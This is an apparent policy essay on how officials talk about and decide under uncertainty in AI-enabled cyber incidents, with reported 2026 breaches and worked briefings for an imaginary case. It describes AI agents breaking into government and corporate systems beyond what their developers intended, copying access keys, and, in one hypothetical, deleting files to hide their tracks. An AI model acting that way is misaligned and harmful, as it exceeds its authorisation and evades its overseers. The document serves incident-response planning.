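Once ministers' staff knew about the break-in, they worried that OpenAI might announce it before the government did. Prime Minister Albanese announced it first, in a speech at the United Nations, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "Australia's extreme concern" (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*). The public learned of it four days after his office did, which is reasonably quick.

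His statements were mostly about the company. OpenAI said, more mildly, that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Carrillo (2026) in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*. A patient reading either statement would mainly have wanted to know whether a stranger had seen their medical history and whether they needed to do anything. The government knew of no access to personal medical records. Coker (2026) notes in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had accessed non-public files, which a reader could easily have taken to mean patients' files.

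The known extent of this incident also changed, this time both growing and shrinking. When the news broke, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised. By 12 October, Australia's position, as Narayan summarised it in a speech, was that there was no evidence of wider compromise.

Albanese said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The threat of charges may make companies more careful with their agents, but it could also make their lawyers slower to let them report incidents, much as the L'Aquila prosecution led one seismologist to conclude that scientists should keep quiet. A government that wants both care and prompt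 reporting could punish delayed reporting more heavily than the breach itself, so that a company that finds evidence of a breach in its logs is always better off reporting it that day.

### "Does indicate", "we are confirming", "suggested"

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions pays the state pension and most benefits for people of working age. In late November it took its online services down after a cyberattack.

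| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Attackers first get in | Not public |
| Department notices suspicious activity | 25 November, evening |
| Department takes services offline | 26 November |
| First advice to a minister | Not public |
| Press reports that services are offline | 27 November |
| Ministers describe the attack as AI-enabled | 30 November |
| Department still restoring services, with no estimate of cost | 3 December |

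The detection time comes only from *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026), published on a small technology site, so it needs confirmation. The date of the incident is also unsettled. In a parliamentary exchange, *Department for Work and Pensions* (Snowden and Greenwood, 2026), the MP who asked about the cost and the minister who answered both placed the incident on Friday 27 November, a day after the shutdown, though they may have been using the date when they heard about it. Anyone who later tries to work out how fast the attack moved will need the hour, so an adviser should record separately when something happened, when somebody noticed and when the minister heard.

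On Monday 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the cyberattack on the British government "does indicate" the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he went further and said "we are confirming" that AI had enabled the attack. His office said the same day that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI tools. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the department, told the Commons that it believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports these statements together.

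These phrases express different levels of confidence. "Suggested" leaves plenty of room to be wrong, "does indicate" is stronger, and "confirming" implies that the question is closed. Burnham gave no new evidence between his first phrase and his second. He was speaking to MPs without a script and may just have chosen a firmer word. But newspapers will quote the firmer one, so the adviser who prepared him could have given him a single sentence to repeat, with a probability in it.

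Nobody has published the assessment behind any of these phrases. The government has not said which agency made it, what the attack involved, or whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. That last distinction matters to a response team because an arrest might stop people who are using AI as a tool, whereas an AI agent might carry on.

### What speed can show

Speed is some evidence of AI, but how much depends on how often attackers without AI are equally fast. Take some invented figures. Before looking at the attack, an analyst thinks there is an even chance that it used AI. Suppose 80 per cent of AI-enabled attacks move this fast, and so do 40 per cent of the others. The chance that this one used AI becomes:

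(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

If only 10 per cent of ordinary attacks move this fast, the probability that the attack was AI-enabled rises to 89 per cent. If ordinary attacks are fast just as often as AI-enabled ones, the probability stays at 50 per cent, because speed is not evidence either way. None of these figures is high enough to justify the word "confirming".

Ordinary attacks are probably often fast. In January 2003 Slammer, a program of no more than a few hundred bytes, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. The agent that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That averages about three a minute over four days, and a simple script could go faster. The agent may have worked in bursts, but its speed would not have shown that it was an AI.

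The pattern of those actions is more telling, because most failed and the agent kept replacing failed approaches with new ones. Hugging Face's engineers thought this adaptability was what AI agents changed, along with the amount of evidence defenders have to read. A script repeats itself when blocked, and a human team would need a lot of people to try thousands of different approaches in a few days. Burnham mentioned the "nature" of the activity as well as its speed, so his advisers may have seen a similar pattern.

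He also described the activity "when the attack became apparent". An attacker can prepare quietly for weeks and then move quickly at the end. Defenders who don't notice the attack until then will think the whole attack was fast.

AI companies usually have better evidence. In July, OpenAI, which could look in its own systems, identified the models. If the people who attacked the benefits department used a commercial model, its developer may have a record of their requests, and an adviser could ask the main companies to search for it. If the attackers ran an open model on their own machines, the developer would have no such record.

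Shortly before the attack, the National Cyber Security Centre had also reported "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI. That rise makes AI involvement more likely, even before anyone examines the details of this attack. But this reasoning would be circular if the centre had classed those earlier attacks as AI-assisted because they were fast.

Based on the public evidence, an adviser might have written: "We think it is likely, about 70 per cent, that the attackers used AI tools. Our confidence is low because we are relying on how the attack looked from our side. We have asked the AI companies to check their records and expect answers on Thursday." The 70 per cent is only an example, and secret intelligence could justify a higher figure.

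It is unclear whether the label helped anybody on 30 November. The department had shut its services four days earlier without needing it. It brought in 600 extra staff to answer telephones, and pension and benefit payments continued. The National Cyber Security Centre had also stressed that AI-assisted attacks were using familiar weaknesses, so the advice to other departments was the same whether or not AI was involved. Those departments can learn from the label that the next attack could move faster than their staff can. But the label may also make the breach seem like nobody's fault, which would be too generous because the government had admitted in January that its approach to cyber security had failed for years.

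Burnham said there was "no evidence at this point" that anyone had taken personal data. The department also reported no evidence of data loss, but acknowledged that some affected systems held personal data. "At this point" is a useful qualification because it makes clear that the answer may change. Claimants would have learned more from being told how many of those systems investigators had examined.

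### "Likely, if not inevitable"

British ministers had been warning of something like this for weeks. In his speech on 12 October, Narayan said, "It seems likely, if not inevitable, that our own cyber defences will be breached," according to Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026). He said this just after describing the Australian case, and added that it concerned him.

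The phrase covers a very wide range of probabilities, since "likely" starts at 55 per cent on the British yardstick and "inevitable" can only mean 100. Reporters will tend to choose the top of such a range. The next day, Ingham (2026) dropped "likely" in *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable* and turned a breach of defences into a major AI-powered attack. The second change altered the meaning more, because many breaches are trivial.

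On 3 November Narayan went further, calling a breach "extremely likely" in both the public and the private sector and saying that neither was ready (Stan, 2026, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*). The attack on the benefits department came about three weeks later. He had named no period or level of harm, so almost any break-in at any time would have fitted his warning, and this one is little evidence that he forecast well.

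The case for speaking this way is that people who think they are safe don't prepare. Narayan could also point out that understating the danger would have looked terrible by the end of November. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages generally work, which supports him. But his approach risks encouraging fatalism. A hospital manager who hears that a breach is inevitable may reasonably wonder why they should spend money on preventing one.

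Some simple arithmetic shows why that manager would be wrong. Suppose there are 300 public bodies, each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach this year, and the breaches are independent. The chance that at least one of them suffers a breach is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

So a serious breach somewhere in the public sector can be almost certain even when each body has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one. The minister's warning doesn't change how much a hospital gains by halving its own risk. "Extremely likely in the UK" is useful to the people who run the national response, but a minister who uses the phrase should add that a particular hospital can learn very little from it about its own risk.

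It helped that the prediction on 12 October came with news of what the government was doing. The Cabinet Office announced that two pilot projects had used AI to find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in government systems, and that officials would look at ways to report near misses. Narayan told his audience that the government would use "every power at our disposal". In September he had given other countries a similarly practical message, to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). People who heard the whole speech probably came away thinking that something could be done, but those who saw only a headline got the prediction without any instructions.

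Even in the full version of the speech, most of the actions were for the government or for AI companies, which Narayan told not to release systems they couldn't control. The speech gave the manager of a hospital or a council less to do, and in this respect it was weaker than the winter-storm advice that American households received before the year 2000.

Burnham's language on 30 November was gloomier. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told MPs "We're at the tipping point" and cited a warning from AISI that AI could advance faster than people can control it. The warning deserved a public hearing. But he was answering for an attack that officials had not fully explained, and people waiting to make a benefit claim could not act on the warning.

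The benefits department's incident was more encouraging, because the department kept paying pensions after its defences failed. A minister could use it to explain that a service can often prevent harm even if it can't prevent a breach: "Somebody will get into one of our systems this winter. When it happened last month, we kept paying pensions. By January I want every hospital and council to have spent one morning running its most important service with the computers off."

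## Offering options when probabilities are disputed, with a worked briefing

Officials sometimes have to choose before their advisers agree on the odds, and in some emergencies the advisers never do. Researchers have worked on this problem for more than twenty years. Their full methods require computers and months of work, but the most useful part fits on one sheet of paper.

In this imaginary incident, an AI developer telephones the British government at six o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Overnight, some of its agents strayed from an internal coding test and got into the systems of two outside companies, one that forty councils use to transfer files and one that runs payrolls. The agents also copied access keys (the long passwords that programs use to log in to each other) for accounts on about 600 other services. The developer has stopped every agent it can see.

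The agents may be contained, meaning that none is still running. They may be active on the two known services. Or they may have used the keys to spread to some of the other 600, and nobody knows which ones.

Ministers can keep watching while investigators work. They can isolate the model and the two named companies for a day, so that the developer suspends the model for all its customers, and the councils and employers disconnect. Or they can order a broad shutdown, in which every public body disconnects from all 600 services until somebody has checked them. This table gives the cost of each option from now on, in arbitrary units that cover lost services as well as damage by the agents:

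| Option | Contained | Active on known services | Spread to unknown services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Isolate for a day | 10 | 12 | 60 |
| Broad shutdown | 50 | 50 | 55 |

Isolation causes little disruption, but it doesn't do much about agents on services that nobody has identified. The shutdown does about the same harm whatever the agents have done, because most of that harm comes from the disruption.

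### Choosing by regret

The regret of an option is the difference between what it costs and what the best option would have cost in the same circumstances. If the agents have spread, the best option is the broad shutdown, at 55. Watching would cost 100, so its regret is 45. The same subtraction for every entry gives:

| Option | Contained | Active on known services | Spread to unknown services | Largest regret |
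|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0 | 28 | 45 | 45 |
| Isolate for a day | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Broad shutdown | 50 | 38 | 0 | 50 |

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is isolation, which is never more than 10 units worse than the best choice. The rule uses no probabilities, so the advisers don't have to agree on any.

An official who asks only "What's the worst that could happen?" is using a different rule, perhaps without noticing. The worst-case losses are 100 for watching, 60 for isolation and 55 for the shutdown, so that official would order the shutdown. Its loss would be 5 units smaller than isolation's in the worst case, but 40 units larger if the agents had already stopped.

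In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025), the economist Charles Manski worries that analysts often get a precise estimate of a policy's effects only by making strong assumptions. Weaker, more believable assumptions may give only a range, and he argues for using minimax regret to choose a policy in that case. An adviser two hours into an AI incident also has to compare options without a precise estimate, and has much less data.

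### When the odds don't matter, and when they do

Advisers who do have probabilities can use them to find out whether their disagreement affects the decision. Suppose investigators search the two named companies and find no agent running, so the agents have either stopped or spread. If p is the chance that they have spread, the expected costs are:

- keep watching: 100p
- isolate: 10(1 − p) + 60p = 10 + 50p
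- broad shutdown: 50(1 − p) + 55p = 50 + 5p

Isolation costs less than watching when p is above 10/50, or 20 per cent, and less than the shutdown when p is below 40/45, or about 89 per cent. An adviser who puts the chance of wide spread at 25 per cent and another who puts it at 70 per cent should therefore both support isolation. They can stop arguing about the odds for now and tell the minister that they agree on what to do.

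The case for isolation over watching is stronger if the agents could still be active on the known services. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they are, isolation is the better option whenever the chance of wide spread is above about 5 per cent.

The agreement depends on the costs, though. Suppose an engineer argues that a broad shutdown would cost only 20, not 55, if the agents have spread. That could be less than the 50 it costs if the agents have stopped, because many of the 600 services may already be out of action, and disconnecting from a broken service does little further harm. The shutdown's expected cost becomes 50 − 30p, and isolation has the lower expected cost only when p is below 40/80, or 50 per cent. The adviser who puts p at 70 per cent should now support the shutdown, while the one who puts it at 25 per cent should still support isolation.

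Writing s for the shutdown's cost when the agents have spread, the upper limit is 40/(100 − s):

| Shutdown's cost if the agents have spread | Isolation beats the shutdown when the chance of spread is below |
|---|---|
| 60 | 100% |
| 55 | 89% |
| 40 | 67% |
| 20 | 50% |

So the most useful call may be to the network engineers who know what a shutdown would achieve. The advisers could easily argue for another hour about whether the agents have spread and be no closer to agreement.

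### From nine numbers to thousands of futures

A table with nine costs is a small version of robust decision making, which RAND set out in 2003 in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The study dealt with policies whose effects last for decades, where forecasts have a poor record. The method is to look for actions today that would turn out reasonably well in most of the futures people can imagine, rather than to predict which future will occur. Such a strategy is called "robust", though it may not be the best choice in any single future, just as isolation is not the best choice if the agents have stopped or if they have spread.

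RAND's analysts sort the problem into four parts. In the imaginary incident, the uncertainties are where the agents are and what they will do next. The levers are the three options, and the measures are the losses that ministers care about. The relationships are the links among the other three parts, such as how quickly an agent with a valid key can move to another service. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the work as a cycle. Analysts run a plan that officials are considering through a model under many different assumptions, then search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails. Officials use those conditions to improve the plan, and the analysts test it again.

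RAND tried this on global sustainable development, with its own experts standing in for people with different values. The team rejected several strategies before it found one that performed well under all four value systems. That strategy called for setting environmental milestones ten years ahead and adjusting policy every year to reach them, within cost limits. The experts then invented surprises to try to make it fail. Finally, the team described the few futures in which it would still fail, so that anyone adopting it would know the risks they were accepting.

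An adviser can copy that last step in one sentence, by telling ministers that choosing isolation means betting that a broad shutdown would do little better if the agents have spread. Ministers may be happy to make that bet, but they should know they are making it.

Comparing the options under several sets of values also helps, because departments often disagree about costs as much as about odds. If the payroll company's customers think a needless day of isolation costs 20 units rather than 10, isolation beats watching only when the chance of spread is above 33 per cent. The adviser who puts that chance at 25 per cent would then prefer to keep watching.

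*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI. It argues that plans made under deep uncertainty tend to fail either because people can't agree on their assumptions and nothing happens, or because they plan confidently for one future and get another. It also argues that AI companies' safety policies work well for deciding whether a single company should release a model, but poorly when events spread beyond that company. This matches the incidents of 2026, in which developers, victims and governments had no settled way of working together.

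### Waiting, and steps that officials can undo

Officials who are unsure often want to wait for more information. They can work out roughly how much waiting is worth.

Two hours after the developer's call, suppose the advisers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the agents are contained, a 50 per cent chance that they are active on the known services and a 20 per cent chance that they have spread. Isolation then has an expected cost of 21, against 40 for watching and 51 for the shutdown. If ministers could learn the truth before choosing, they would pick the best option each time, at an average cost of:

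(0.3 × 0) + (0.5 × 12) + (0.2 × 55) = 17

Perfect information is therefore worth 4 units. If the agents would do more than 4 units of harm while investigators looked for it, ministers should isolate them first and investigate afterwards. The regret table shows that isolation is never more than 10 units worse than the best option, so perfect information can't be worth more than 10 units, whatever the odds.

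Isolation also lets ministers change their minds. If it causes harm at a steady rate through the day, lifting it after six hours would limit the harm from a false alarm to about 2.5 units. A broad shutdown might take three days to undo, because somebody has to check and reconnect each of the 600 services. When two options look about equally good, the one officials can undo faster is usually better.

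"Keep watching" is only partly reversible. Ministers can isolate the companies later, but they can't undo what the agents do in the meantime. If the agents copy the payroll records at nine o'clock, isolating the company at ten won't retrieve the copies. Some technical steps are irreversible in a less obvious way. Wiping an infected machine removes the agent but also destroys the evidence of where it went, so investigators should copy the disk first.

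Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, warn that people facing uncertainty often do nothing or make the long-term outlook worse. In *What happens in COBR*, Simon Baugh, who has run the British government's communications service, recalls that early action sometimes reduced a risk and that sometimes the risk receded by itself, but that the work was "rarely wasted". This is one insider's recollection, and he was not counting harms such as cancelled appointments or late wages. His observation applies best to cheap steps that cause little disruption, such as printing a paper copy of the payroll.

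### Triggers that work at three in the morning

An adaptive plan consists of an initial option and triggers for changing it. The ten-year milestones in RAND's study worked this way, as does the "safety valve" that Popper and colleagues suggest for climate policy, which relaxes emissions limits if meeting them becomes too expensive. Later researchers developed the idea under names such as dynamic adaptive planning, mostly for problems that unfold slowly. In a live incident, the same kind of plan may start and finish within two days.

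A trigger needs a threshold and someone who is watching for it and knows whom to call. The plan should also set a deadline for the result and specify what happens if it is missed. Otherwise officials may mistake a late result for good news, because nobody has reported a problem. The Cabinet Office's *Amber Book* already expects departments to write thresholds into their response plans, and reaching one can lead to a COBR meeting. A plan also needs triggers for standing down, or officials may keep an expensive precaution in place because nobody wants to be the one who ended it too early.

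The limits of 20 and 89 per cent help advisers to choose their triggers. Suppose the chance that the agents have spread is 40 per cent. A clean search of the other services brings it down to 20 per cent if the search would have found the agents five times in eight:

(0.4 × 3/8) ÷ (0.4 × 3/8 + 0.6) = 0.20

Raising the probability of spread to 89 per cent would take a finding that is 12 times as likely if the agents have spread as if they have stopped. A failed login is much weaker evidence than that, because most services record failed logins every day. A successful login with one of the copied keys would be more than enough.

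### Three ways the table can mislead

A minister with half an hour can't commission the analysis that RAND describes, which may use anything from hundreds to millions of scenarios. The small table is quick, but it leaves out a lot, including how the agents might respond to each option. A better approach is to do the analysis beforehand. A department could spend several months testing its options against many versions of an agent break-in, then keep a page of thresholds for the duty officer.

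The costs are also guesses, and they may come from people with an interest in them. A developer that loses money when its model is off has a reason to make isolation look expensive. Officials can ask how wrong a figure would have to be to change the choice. On the regret table, isolation could cost 35 units more in every column before watching did as well. On the advisers' probabilities at hour 2, it could cost 19 more. These margins don't show that the cost estimates are right, but they do show that a small error in isolation's cost wouldn't change the choice.

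The most serious problem is that regret depends on which bad outcomes somebody thought to list. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth possibility, that agents which notice the isolation will delete files to cover their tracks. In that case the losses would be 20 for watching, 90 for isolation and 60 for the shutdown. Isolation's largest regret rises to 70, while watching stays at 45 and the shutdown at 50, so minimax regret picks watching. The rule gives the new possibility the same weight whether its chance is one in three or one in a million. An essay in Law & Liberty similarly argues that people who reasoned this way about Covid-19 ignored probabilities and the costly trade-offs in their policies.

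That criticism is fair, and the remedy is to bring back rough probabilities. On the hour 2 estimates, watching has the lower expected loss only if the chance that isolation would provoke the agents is above about 21 per cent. An adviser who can't say whether the chance is 2 per cent or 10 may still be confident that it is below 21.

Evidence also doesn't change the regret table until it rules out a possibility completely. If investigators searched for a week and the chance of spread fell to 1 per cent, the table would still favour isolation. It is therefore a good guide in the first hours, when nobody can defend a probability, but it doesn't help officials decide when to end isolation.

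### What to borrow from real briefing formats

Emergency services have standard forms because people under pressure forget things. British responders send a first report called M/ETHANE, which is explained by JESIP, their programme for working together. Under H, for hazards, the responder lists those that are present, suspected or could arise, and under A, for access, the routes that are safe to use. In an AI incident, the adviser should probably say which telephone lines and chat systems are safe to use, since an agent inside the office network might be able to read messages about the incident.

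American responders use a longer form for serious incidents. NIFC's *Incident Status Summary (ICS 209)* covers how the incident might develop over the next 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and what the situation should look like when the response ends. The form's readers include elected officials, according to the Kansas State Fire Marshal's *ICS 209 Incident Status Summary*. The fixed times are worth copying, because "it could spread" is much less useful than "it could reach 50 more services by tomorrow morning".

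The Cabinet Office wants COBR's shared summary to include the main facts and figures, developments, decisions and trends, and the decisions coming up next. The UK government asks for new information in each scientific situation report to be highlighted, usually in red, so that readers can see what has changed. It also wants advice on possible solutions to cover timing, cost and the people needed. *Decision Support Tools for Risk, Emergency and Crisis Management* (2015), from the government's former Emergency Planning College, reduces all this to five questions: what, so what, where to, what now and what if.

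Baugh suggests starting from the decisions leaders might have to make, then asking which facts would settle them. The imaginary briefings below follow his order, so each opens with the decision. All these formats come from practice, and their popularity is only weak evidence that they improve decisions. But they do prevent simple omissions, such as forgetting to say when the next update will come.

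### Hour 2

> **8 a.m., Tuesday.** Ministers need to decide by 8.30 whether to isolate the model and two companies.
>
> **Known:** At 6 a.m. the developer told us that its agents had got into a file-transfer company and a payroll company, and had copied keys to about 600 other services. It says it has stopped every agent it can see.
>
> **Not known:** We don't know whether any agents are still running or have used the keys. Nobody outside the developer has seen its logs. We have asked for them by 10.
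>
> **Likelihoods:** Our confidence in these figures is low, because we are relying on the developer's account.
>
> - Central case, about 50 per cent: Agents are still active on the two named services and nowhere else.
> - Worst case, about 20 per cent: Agents have spread to some of the other 600.
> - Best case, about 30 per cent: The agents have all stopped.
>
> **Options, with harm scores if the agents have stopped, are active on the two services, or have spread:**
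>
> - Keep watching: 0, 40 or 100. We can isolate later, but we can't recover anything the agents take before then.
> - Isolate the model and the two companies for a day: 10, 12 or 60. Forty councils can't transfer files, and some people will get their wages a day late. We can reconnect in two hours.
> - Order a broad shutdown: 50, 50 or 55. Public bodies lose 600 services. Reconnecting takes about three days.
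>
> Under every option, we will ask all 600 services to cancel the copied keys.
>
> **Triggers:** If any other service confirms a login with a copied key, we will bring you a decision on the shutdown within 30 minutes. If the logs haven't arrived by 10, we will tell you, and we will stop relying on the developer's word that its agents have stopped.
>
> **Dissent:** One of our five specialists thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agents have all stopped, and would keep watching. On her figures, the expected harm from isolating is only slightly higher than from watching.
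>
> **Next update:** 10.30 a.m.

A tired adviser might have sent this draft:

> "The agents have keys to as many as 600 services. They move faster than any human team, and we can't get back what they have copied. Realistically, it is too late to contain this."

The first sentence is true, and the second may be. But the draft encourages fatalism, because it goes straight from what officials can't do to the conclusion that they can't do anything. The last sentence also treats a 20 per cent chance as a certainty. A corrected version would be:

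> "The agents have keys to about 600 services. We can't recall the keys, but each service can cancel its own, which makes the agents' copy useless. We are ringing the 50 largest services first and expect them to have cancelled their keys by noon. There is about a one in five chance that the agents have already used some of the keys."

### Hour 12

The minister chose isolation at 8.30 that morning, and it ends at 8.30 on Wednesday. For simplicity, we assume that another day of each option costs the same as the first.

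> 6 p.m., Tuesday. Ministers need to decide tonight whether to extend the isolation for a second day.
>
> **Known:** NEW: Investigators have searched both named companies and found no agent running. NEW: The developer's logs arrived at 1 p.m., three hours late. They show which keys the agents copied, but not what happened on other companies' machines. NEW: 410 of the 600 services have cancelled the keys.
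>
> **Not known:** We don't know whether the agents used any keys before the services cancelled them. The search of the 600 services began at 5 p.m. and has no results yet.
>
> **Central case, about 60 per cent:** The agents have stopped.
>
> **Worst case, about 40 per cent, UP FROM 20:** The agents have spread. Nobody has seen them anywhere new. We raised the figure because we have ruled out the possibility that they were active only on the two named services.
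>
> **Options, with the estimated harm from each:**
>
> - End the isolation now and keep watching: 0 if the agents have stopped, 100 if they have spread. We can isolate again within an hour, but can't undo any damage done before then.
> - Extend the isolation for a day: 10 if stopped, 60 if spread. We can reconnect in two hours.
> - Order a broad shutdown: 50 if stopped, 55 if spread. Reconnecting takes about three days.
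>
> **Triggers:** If any service confirms a login with a copied key, we will ring you within 30 minutes about the shutdown. If the search covers 400 services and finds nothing, we will lower the chance of spread to about 18 per cent and come back to you about ending the isolation.
>
> **Dissent:** Our specialists put the chance of spread at anything from 25 to 70 per cent. At either figure, extending the isolation has the lowest expected harm. One engineer thinks the harm from a shutdown would be only 20 if the agents have spread. If he is right, the shutdown is the better choice when the chance of spread is above 50 per cent. We are checking his figure.
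>
> **Next update:** 10 p.m., with the result of that check.

The rise from 20 to 40 per cent is easy to get wrong. That morning, the advisers gave 30 per cent to "contained" and 20 per cent to "spread". When the search ruled out the remaining 50 per cent, those two possibilities had to share the whole 100, so each of them doubled. (This assumes that a clean search was equally likely in both cases.) The good news about the two companies therefore made the worst case more likely. A press officer could easily have turned it into this:

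> "Experts have checked both affected companies and found no trace of the agents. There is no evidence that any other service is affected, and we expect a return to normal tomorrow."

The search of the other services had no results yet, and the prediction about tomorrow has nothing behind it at all. The draft would give false reassurance just as the advisers were becoming more worried. A better version for the public would be:

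> "We have searched the two companies and the agents are no longer running there. We have only just started searching about 600 other services they may have reached. If one of those services asks you to change your password, please do it today on its official website. We will report our findings at nine tomorrow morning."

The Cabinet Office's own guidance supports the correction. It calls for public messages that put factual advice ahead of reassurance, acknowledge uncertainty and focus on how well the recommended actions work.

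### Hour 48

> 6 a.m., Thursday. Ministers need to decide by 8.30 whether to reconnect the two companies.
>
> **Known:** NEW: Investigators have searched 500 of the 600 services and found no use of the copied keys. NEW: All but 12 services have cancelled the keys. CORRECTION: The logs show that the agents got into the two companies on Saturday, not Monday night as we told you. The searches cover the whole period.
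>
> **Not known:** We have no results from the last 100 services. We don't yet know why the agents left the test, so the developer can't promise that the model won't do it again.
>
> **Central case, about 90 per cent:** The agents have stopped.
>
> **Worst case, about 10 per cent:** The agents are on one of the services we haven't searched.
>
> **Options:** Each has two harm scores, the first if the agents have stopped and the second if they have spread.
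>
> - Reconnect both companies and keep watching: 0 or 100. We can disconnect them again within an hour.
> - Reconnect the file-transfer company today and the payroll company tomorrow: 5 or 80. We can stop halfway.
> - Extend the isolation for a day: 10 or 60. Some people will wait another day for their wages.
>
> We no longer offer the broad shutdown, which would be justified only if the agents had almost certainly spread. Under every option, the developer has agreed to keep the model out of tests with internet access.
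>
> **Triggers:** If any service confirms a login with a copied key, we will disconnect both companies and ring you. If we don't have results from the last 100 services by 6 p.m., we will tell you which ones haven't answered.
>
> **Dissent:** One specialist now puts the chance that the agents have spread at 28 per cent, down from 70 on Tuesday, and would extend the isolation. The others would reconnect.
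>
> **Next update:** 6 p.m.

The new estimates come from the same calculation as in the hospital case. The search has covered five-sixths of the services, so a clean result lowers the team's estimate from 40 per cent to 10 and the dissenter's from 70 to 28. The team and the dissenter treated the evidence in the same way, but because they started with different estimates, they end up on opposite sides of the 20 per cent limit. Their disagreement therefore affects the decision on Thursday, although it did not on Tuesday.

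Reconnecting in stages is a compromise. If the probability is 10 per cent, its expected cost is 12.5, compared with 10 for reconnecting both companies and 15 for waiting. If the probability is 28 per cent, its expected cost is 26, compared with 28 for reconnecting both and 24 for waiting. It never has the lowest expected cost, but it is within 2.5 of the lowest at both probabilities, so a minister who can't tell which specialist to believe could reasonably choose it.

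### Choices that remain disputed

None of these briefings includes a recommendation, though some advisers would add one, and the philosopher Jonathan Birch partly supports them. In *Science and policy in extremis*, Birch (2021) calls advice "normatively light" if it explains what each option would do, and "normatively heavy" if it endorses one. He thinks advisers should normally keep their advice light so that voters can hold ministers responsible for the choice, but that they may recommend an option in a grave emergency. SAGE's advice in March 2020, he found, blurred the line with phrases such as "the science supports", which let advisers recommend an option without admitting it.

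In the imaginary incident, a recommendation would probably help at hour 2, because the minister has half an hour and most of the advisers agree. They could add, "We would isolate, because we think a late payday does much less harm than a stolen payroll." The minister can then see the value judgement and reject it if they disagree. At hour 48 the expected costs are close and the advisers are split, so a recommendation would mostly reflect whose judgement the author preferred.

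It is harder to decide who should judge how bad each outcome would be. Comparing late wages with stolen records is a matter of values, which suggests that ministers should do it, but the figures also depend on technical facts, such as how quickly an agent can copy a payroll. Birch calls such judgements "mixed", and points out that SAGE once described the choice between starting with strict or mild measures as political, although it depended partly on epidemiology. Ministers could settle the values before an incident by agreeing how bad a day without wages is compared with, say, a day without a council's housing service. Advisers would then only have to estimate how many days of each to expect.

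Advisers also disagree about how much attention the worst case should get. Birch thinks SAGE's biggest mistake in early 2020 was relying too heavily on one set of worst-case assumptions. A briefing with two cases is easy to remember, but it may omit a third that calls for a different response, as the possibility of provoking the agents did. Before the briefing goes to the minister, advisers can give someone who hasn't worked on it five minutes to identify what is missing.

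A trigger can act automatically or wait for a decision. In the hour 48 briefing, a confirmed login disconnects both companies before anyone rings the minister, while the shutdown always waits for a decision. This difference seems right here because officials can undo the disconnection in two hours. But someone could set off an automatic rule deliberately. A person who wanted to stop the councils' file transfers could do so with one copied key, so the government might be wise not to publish the rule until the incident is over.
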